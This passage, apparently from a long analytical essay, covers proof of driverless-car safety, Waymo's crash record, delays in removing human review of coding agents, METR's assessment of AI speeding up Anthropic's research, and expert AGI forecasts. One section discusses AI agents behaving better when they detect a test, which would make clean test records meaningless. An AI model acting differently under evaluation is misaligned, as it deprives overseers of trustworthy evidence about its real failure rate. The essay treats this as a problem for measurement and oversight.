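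These are the most favourable cases, since they assume that nothing goes wrong. To measure a fatality rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²), which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate. Showing that cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove driverless cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

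Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Earlier that year it put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, so the fleet must have passed RAND's number of 275 million in early July. Kalra and Paddock were still right about the order of events, because Waymo drove almost all of those miles after it had opened the service to the public.

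The total doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths either. RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, and at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them as a separate category.

### How the driver left the car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 0 car at most warns the driver or helps briefly, and a Level 1 car assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that this monotonous task wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust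 the system too much. Approval requests seem to have had a similar effect on Claude Code's users.

A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, with someone in the driver's seat who takes over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to supervise, as long as the car stays within set limits such as a mapped city and suitable weather. A Level 5 car would have no such limits, but none exists. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so the company could remove the driver one city at a time.

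Executives often gave dates for this.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals, in volume, by 2021 | Ford never launched one, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed, closed in 2022 |
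| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

All four forecasters had cars or shares to sell, so their forecasts are hardly a fair sample of expert opinion. But extrapolation also did badly, even after Waymo had removed the driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo had grown from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive was forecasting a million by the end of the year, according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*.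 Geo News' *Waymo robotaxi's availability, expansion to more states, and new features* reported that the company also planned to open in London in 2026. In September, Holt (2026), in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*, described its international expansion as still to come.

Google started the project in 2009 and gave its first ride on public roads with nobody else in the car in 2015. Public service followed in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The driverless distance in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). By 1 September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Las Vegas followed later that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi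 Service in Las Vegas*. In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company had enlarged five of its service areas within a week.

Waymo removed the driver long before it had the miles to show that this was safe. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with up to three injuries per million miles, nearly four times the human rate that RAND used. Waymo relied on a safety case, a structured argument from simulations, track tests and other evidence that a particular release poses no unreasonable risk. In one simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started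 it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The road data have since supported that decision. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives that rate as 80% below the human rate. The most recent peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crash rates, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek reports that it found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. Waymo's running totals, which use the same methods, show about three serious-injury crashes through June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 58.

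Waymo's staff wrote those studies, so the work of Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is a useful check. They read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. IIHS has submitted the study to a journal. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers.

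Some of this gap may come from how Waymo operates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars in the IIHS study didn't use freeways and often drove empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set one off have fallen by 82% too. Empty seats seem very unlikely to explain most of the difference.

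People still help Waymo's cars. When a car meets something unusual, it can request information about the scene from a remote worker. Waymo says this help is part of why it could expand safely, and that the software still does the driving. The arrangement resembles the billing company's exception review, except that the system being supervised triggers the review. It also requires enough people on call. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars requested help at dark traffic lights at once, and some blocked the road while they waited.

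### Where software agents differ from cars

Agents can collect evidence much faster than cars can. Anthropic's internal agents made over a billion monitored decisions in August, and a model with many customers might edit payments code 40,000 times in a day. Many of their mistakes are also reversible, unlike a collision. The billing company can release a change to 1% of its customers, watch for complaints and restore the old version within minutes. The company needs no permit to do this, whereas Waymo needed approval from Nevada's transport regulator before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas. Rules are stricter for agents in banking or medicine, but most software owners can release changes without approval.

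However, these trials provide less evidence than they appear to. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that RAND's inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But AI companies replace their models every few months. Suppose one change in ten touches the payments code, so the billing company makes 1,000 such changes a year, and a new model arrives every four months. Each model then makes about 333 payments changes before the next one replaces it. A perfect record on those changes only rules out failure rates above 0.9%, which is 120 times too high.

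Waymo has this problem too, because it pools miles from many software versions. It argues that safety researchers commonly pool data this way, and it assesses each release separately before deploying it. Pooling is reasonable if new versions are rarely worse than old ones. But OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy in the respect that matters most here.

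Agents' tasks also vary more than driving does. Waymo's record in Phoenix can be used to predict a fair amount about its next million miles there, but less about its driving in Austin. An agent might fix a spelling mistake and change how the company calculates tax on the same day, and a thousand successful spelling fixes are almost no evidence that it can handle tax changes.

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but copies of a model share blind spots. Suppose 30,000 clean trials consist of 300 kinds of task attempted 100 times each, and all the copies succeed or fail together on each kind. There are then effectively only 300 trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, not 0.01%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same kind of task cuts the effective number of trials to about 2,750. Shared blind spots also cause losses to occur at the same time,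 whereas human engineers rarely make the same mistake at a thousand companies at once.

The hardest problem to fix is that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in the early 2010s, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can pick up on signs of a test without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. If an agent fails less often in tests than in real work, no number of clean tests puts an upper bound on its real failure rate. The evidence has to come from ordinary work, which the agent can't easily tell apart from a test, and someone has to check that work for long enough to learn how often the agent fails.

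Pooling data would solve part of this. A hundred companies like the billing company would make 100,000 payments changes a year, so they could see 40,000 from one model in about five months, roughly the model's useful life. But they would have to share their failures, and there is no reporting system for faults in billing code comparable to the one for self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report crashes involving those cars, and IIHS still had to discard hundreds of duplicate records and judge by hand which crashes counted.

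### The radiologists who stayed

In 2016, a few months after RAND's report, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, doctors still sign nearly all radiology reports. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. That September, Deena Mousa wrote in Works in Progress that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. Hinton told the Times that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

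He was partly right about the technology. By the end of the 2010s, researchers had models that matched radiologists at spotting particular diseases in particular sets of images. But each tool could typically detect only a few conditions, and many were less accurate on scans from hospitals that weren't in their training data. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job, which includes advising other doctors and talking to patients. To satisfy the law and insurers, a doctor has to answer for the diagnosis, and a patient can die from a missed cancer, so a few minutes of a radiologist's time is worth paying for. Faster reading may also have increased demand, since hospitals order more scans when they get results sooner.

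The financial incentive to remove the supervisor also differs. A taxi company that keeps a safety driver in a self-driving car pays for the software and saves nothing, so it has a strong incentive to remove the driver. A hospital gets much of the benefit while keeping the radiologist, because she works faster with the tool. The billing company is in between, since it already gains a lot with output review but would gain more by dropping the review.

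### How long the delay might be

Waymo took five years to go from its first ride with nobody else in the car to a public service in one area, and eleven years from that ride to reach 15 cities. That is probably a low estimate for driverless cars in general, because Waymo is the company that succeeded. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash was enough to shut down each of two rival programmes. Uber's car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the American state highway-safety association complains that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Under that standard, a developer's cars have to drive much better than a person before it can remove the human supervisor. In radiology, the delay has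 lasted almost a decade so far on the narrow tasks where models first did well.

This change has already happened faster in software. Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, and about eighteen months later it replaced step approval with auto mode as the default. Some users had switched off permission checks even earlier, before anyone had shown that it was safe.

For software work where mistakes do little damage and can be reversed, a median delay of about a year seems reasonable, with an 80% range from zero to four years. Sampling takes the company only weeks, so most of the delay would come from contracts, insurers and managers' habits. Where a rare failure would be ruinous, the median is about seven years, with a range from two to more than twenty. These estimates are judgments from a handful of cases. The second range is wide mainly because the delay depends on whether companies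 pool their evidence and whether an early disaster sets everyone back.

On the earlier estimate, agents could be reliable enough for ordinary billing changes by 2028 or 2029. A one-year delay would still let the company drop routine review before the end of 2031, but a four-year delay would not. For the payments code, the manager should plan to have trained reviewers well into the 2030s, even if the agents turn out not to need them.

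## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People did most of the research behind the trends so far, with some help from AI. If AI systems now do more of that research, and each new system does more than the last, progress will speed up and past rates will understate future ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Going from a 40-hour time horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes about 20 months if every doubling takes 3.6 months. It takes 15 months if each doubling is 13% shorter than the one before, and 32 months if research keeps getting harder and each doubling is 19% longer than the one before. Both percentages come from a model of automated research explained below. The differences grow with more doublings: ten would take 36 months at the constant rate, 21 months if doublings get shorter, and 89 months if they get longer.

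### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR, whose staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to Zvi, the data Anthropic gave them included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power figures, records of how much more efficient its training had become, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

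The main evidence METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. Since October 2025, the line has been 1.9 times as steep as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that.

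This estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models. Zvi thinks the internal models rule out the argument that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. He says someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

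METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. On METR's central estimates, then, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other causes multiply that by about 1.15.

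AI has mostly served as an assistant in its own development. NDTV quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. Anthropic redacted the analysis of why METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power, so outsiders can't check it.

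The redactions weaken the 80% figure most. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and the conclusions did depend on it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. I find the second reason plausible, but the redactions leave the evidence that AI caused the speedup much harder to examine than the evidence that Anthropic sped up.

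METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Zvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of part of the report, includes METR's reasons why the estimate might be wrong. It could be too high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, or because AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

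### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. The company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements.

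METR read both the public risk report containing this judgment and a private version, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Cotra thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", according to a comment that Zvi quotes. The answer may depend on whether to count only the speedup that comes from AI. Anthropic's overall pace has about doubled, but METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is 1.7 times, which falls a little short. The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between 1.7 and 2, so I wouldn't put much weight on either answer. A company that promised precautions before this point should be taking them by now.

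McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in how investors read these figures.

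### Other reasons for the acceleration

Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up after starting behind the best models. A company that is behind can copy methods already known to work, so its own index will rise faster than the frontier does. This explanation can be tested once Anthropic is at the frontier and has nobody to catch up with. If AECI keeps rising at double the old rate through the middle of 2027, catching up will explain very little of the faster rate.

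Anthropic also changed how it trains models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, but Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025, more than halfway through the baseline period. Reasoning models improved much faster than others on most of Epoch AI's measures, so this change would have sped up Anthropic's progress even if its researchers had never used AI.

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data, or run more experiments. METR had headcount and compute figures that outsiders lack, so its judgment deserves some weight, but the part of its report that would show how it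 separated these causes is mostly missing.

OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but since August 2025 the company's internal index has risen only 17% faster than the rate Epoch measures at the frontier. If AI assistance alone could make a company's progress 1.7 times as fast, I would expect a larger increase at OpenAI. The difference may have good explanations, since the two companies build their indices differently and Anthropic may have better research agents. But it gives me another reason to think AI's true contribution at Anthropic is more likely to be below 1.7 than above it. My central estimate is about 1.4, and I'd be surprised if the true figure were below 1.1.

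### Twelve times as productive

Some estimates of AI's effect on research are far larger than METR's. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. These figures describe uplift, or how much more a person gets done with AI than without it, so even if they were accurate, they wouldn't mean that Anthropic was making 12 years of progress in one.

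METR calls the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about their own productivity.

The most careful measurements come from trials in which METR (2026) paid open-source developers to work on their own projects. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026.

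| Trial | Change in time per task when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say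 how long each task had taken.

The slowdown in early 2025 is decent evidence about the tools of that time and about how unreliable self-reports can be. It is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, where researchers use much better models and have reorganised their work around them. Nobody has run a trial like this there. To run one, Anthropic would have to ask its staff to give up AI for half their work, which would slow its research a lot if the tools help as much as staff say.

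AI can also speed up work more than it raises the work's value. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), people reported working about three times as fast with AI but said it had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. For example, an engineer at the billing company might use an agent to spend ten minutes on a report that would otherwise take an hour. If she wouldn't have bothered to write it without the agent, the company has gained much less than fifty minutes of her time.

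Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's total output has more than doubled, if a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a simple model where code accounts for a third of a researcher's output, an eightfold increase in code doubles the output, because the cube root of eight is two. But a line of code may now be less useful, because agents often write longer code than a person would and people may write programs that weren't worth the effort before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

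When researchers get much more done, AI progress speeds up by a much smaller factor, because their experiments still need chips. The post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a case where AI is as useful as letting every employee fit four hours of work into each hour. Its best guess is that AI progress would become about 1.75 times as fast.

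If the speed of progress is proportional to a fixed power of the researchers' output, that guess implies an exponent of 0.4. By the same rule, progress would be 1.7 times as fast with about 3.7 times the output, and 2.7 times as fast with 12 times the output. The gap between the staff's answers and METR's estimate is therefore smaller than the gap between 12 and 2. The staff's figure still seems too high, but METR's would require an uplift well above anything in the developer trials.

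### When better software speeds up research

To see whether research could keep accelerating by itself, suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. The company's software efficiency is the capability it gets from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times this efficiency doubles each time the company's cumulative research doubles.

One more doubling of efficiency then requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But doubling efficiency also lets the same chips do twice as much research each month. The ratio of each doubling's duration to the previous one's is

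2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r).

If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress slows down, even though AI is doing all the research and keeps getting better at it. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, or ten doublings, then takes a little under three years if r is 1.25, five years if r is 1, and more than 12 years if r is 0.8. If r stayed at 1.25, efficiency would become infinite in less than four years. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as researchers run out of improvements.

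Estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. Researchers estimate it by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in research that produced them, but that growth is hard to measure. The number of people working on AI may have grown a hundredfold over the past decade. But newer researchers may be less productive on average, and many of them duplicate each other's work, so the effective growth may have been closer to tenfold. Using tenfold instead of a hundredfold doubles the estimate of r, for example from 0.8 to 1.6. In 2025, Davidson used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

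The formula also assumes full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham at METR discussed a paper on whether feedback from AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself. A rough calculation with the figures above suggests that the feedback isn't that strong yet, even if METR is right about Anthropic. If algorithms normally provide 46% of progress, and growth in computing power didn't speed up, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.7 times as fast.

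Suppose software efficiency doubled three times during the year in which this happened. Each doubling then made research about 1.36 times as fast, whereas under full automation it would have made research twice as fast. With r at 1.25, the next doubling would take 28% longer than the last unless the company also added chips or people. The feedback would sustain itself only if r were above about 2.3. On these assumptions, AI is speeding up research, but the company must still keep adding chips or people to prevent progress from slowing.

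That could change quickly, because the value of 1.36 isn't fixed. When an AI assistant writes code, researchers still choose the experiments and interpret the results. As AI takes over those jobs too, each improvement in the software speeds up a larger part of the work. So weak feedback in 2026 isn't much evidence that it will still be weak in 2028.

Shortages of computing power could limit how much AI speeds up its own development, even if AI research were fully automated. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of chips for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the computing power would make the programme about five times as fast. If that guess is right, a thousand times as many researchers using the same chips would make progress only about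 eight times as fast. This assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of computing power times a fixed power of the number of researchers, and that doubling both doubles the pace.

That is still an enormous acceleration. The limit would be stricter if researchers were a poor substitute for chips. For example, if every useful idea needed its own large training run, adding researchers would soon make almost no difference. But better researchers choose more informative experiments, and more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. The data on how well researchers can substitute for chips are patchy and involve a lot of guesswork, so I think limited computing power is a serious reason to expect less acceleration, but not a reason to rule it out.

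### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecast dates for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI currently multiplies Anthropic's pace of development by 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive, all assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

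| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of automated research | Some time in 2027 |
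| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures model that match METR's estimate | Median of February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. The first method assumes that the recent pace continues and automation doesn't accelerate it further. It gives July or September, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its other inputs. It is probably the most informative of the simple methods, because it shows that the forecast doesn't depend on runaway feedback. But taste is much harder to measure than success on coding tasks, and in METR's own tests, models were weak at judging what makes a good evaluation.

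The second method uses the kind of self-reports that METR calls very weak. Lifland and colleagues agree that the reports may be too optimistic, but think exponential growth may be too conservative. Their fourth method assumes that each additional point on the capabilities index increases uplift by more than the last. It gives December 2027 if the staff's reports are accurate and July if AI did no meaningful automation until a year ago. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain accelerating progress, which is the most uncertain part of the argument.

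For the last method, they ran their full model with many combinations of assumptions and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those runs reached SAR by February 2027. When they also required the factor to have been 1.2 in May, the dates for reaching SAR moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth between May and November than is typical of runs that reach 1.7.

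I think this filtering is a mistake because it treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose METR's estimate was ten times more likely if AI's true contribution was at least 1.7 than if it was lower. A prior probability of 4% would then rise to only about 29%. The authors could reasonably reply that the model that produced the 4% was wrong, and they suggest several ways it might have been. But if the model was wrong about 2026, the runs that passed the filter are also a doubtful guide to 2027.

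The methods agree more than independent estimates would because they share much of their evidence. Most of them rely on METR's figure, Anthropic's automation ratings or its employees' reports. If Anthropic is overestimating how much its AI helps, several of the estimated dates will be too early. The one method that gives 2028 is a weak check on the others because it also uses self-reports.

The automation-level forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A straight line through the February and August figures for research that Claude "leads" (under 1% and 26%) reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-curve passes 90% a year earlier. According to Zvi, Todd extrapolated the same data and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. But a person still approves the work that Claude leads, and the share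 of research done with no human involvement was zero in August, so that share has no trend to extrapolate yet.

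## Why experts disagree and how to weigh them

The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, but most forecasts of comparable milestones are later, some by more than twenty years. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Their latest combined forecast, from December 2024, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports over 1,000 respondents.

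The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026).

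Several people have given forecasts more recently. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that he sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year. Eleven days later, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), in which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared their forecasts. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) paraphrases the forecast that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in February. Patel's own forecast comes from The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026).

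| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, including some robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years | None |
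| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the panel's definition | 50% by 2050 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047 | The same |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
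| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year | Development does not slow |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | The same | 10–20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | None stated |
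| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, with no probability | None stated |

Christiano repeated his warning in lectures that 80,000 Hours published on 1 December. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made his best-known forecast in 2023, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He meant AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much lower bar than most in the table.

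The panel's 2050 median also makes AGI seem closer than the experts expect, because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. The experts gave that only an 80% chance, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A constant hazard of just over 2% a year fits both 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. At that rate, the chance is about 3% by the end of 2027, 11% by the end of 2031, and 20% by the end of 2036, and it reaches 50% only around 2058. These figures are approximate because the 80% and 2050 medians may come from different experts. The same kind of calculation from the Metaculus figures gave 39% by 2031 and 63% by 2036.

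### How much the definitions explain

According to Lee, the panel's definition of AGI requires an AI to outperform a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. SAR covers one occupation, but the AI has to be better at it than the best people in the world.

Neither milestone implies the other. A team of AI systems could outperform every human AI researcher but be poor at negotiating a contract or teaching a class, so it would be an SAR without being the panel's AGI. AI that could do nearly every office job as well as someone in the top 10% would be the panel's AGI, but it might not be an SAR, because a company might still prefer to keep the world's best researchers.

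Matching the definitions removes very little of the disagreement. TED-AI is closer than SAR to the panel's milestone, because AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would also meet the panel's standard, unless it was too expensive. If definitions explained most of the gap, the AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI should be much later than its forecast for SAR. But Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about 3% for its own, somewhat easier milestone.

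The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to build top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) quickly, so choosing one milestone over the other changes its forecast date by months. Someone who expects automated research to speed up progress only a little could reasonably put the two ten years apart. How much the definition matters therefore depends partly on how much the forecaster expects AI to speed up its own development.

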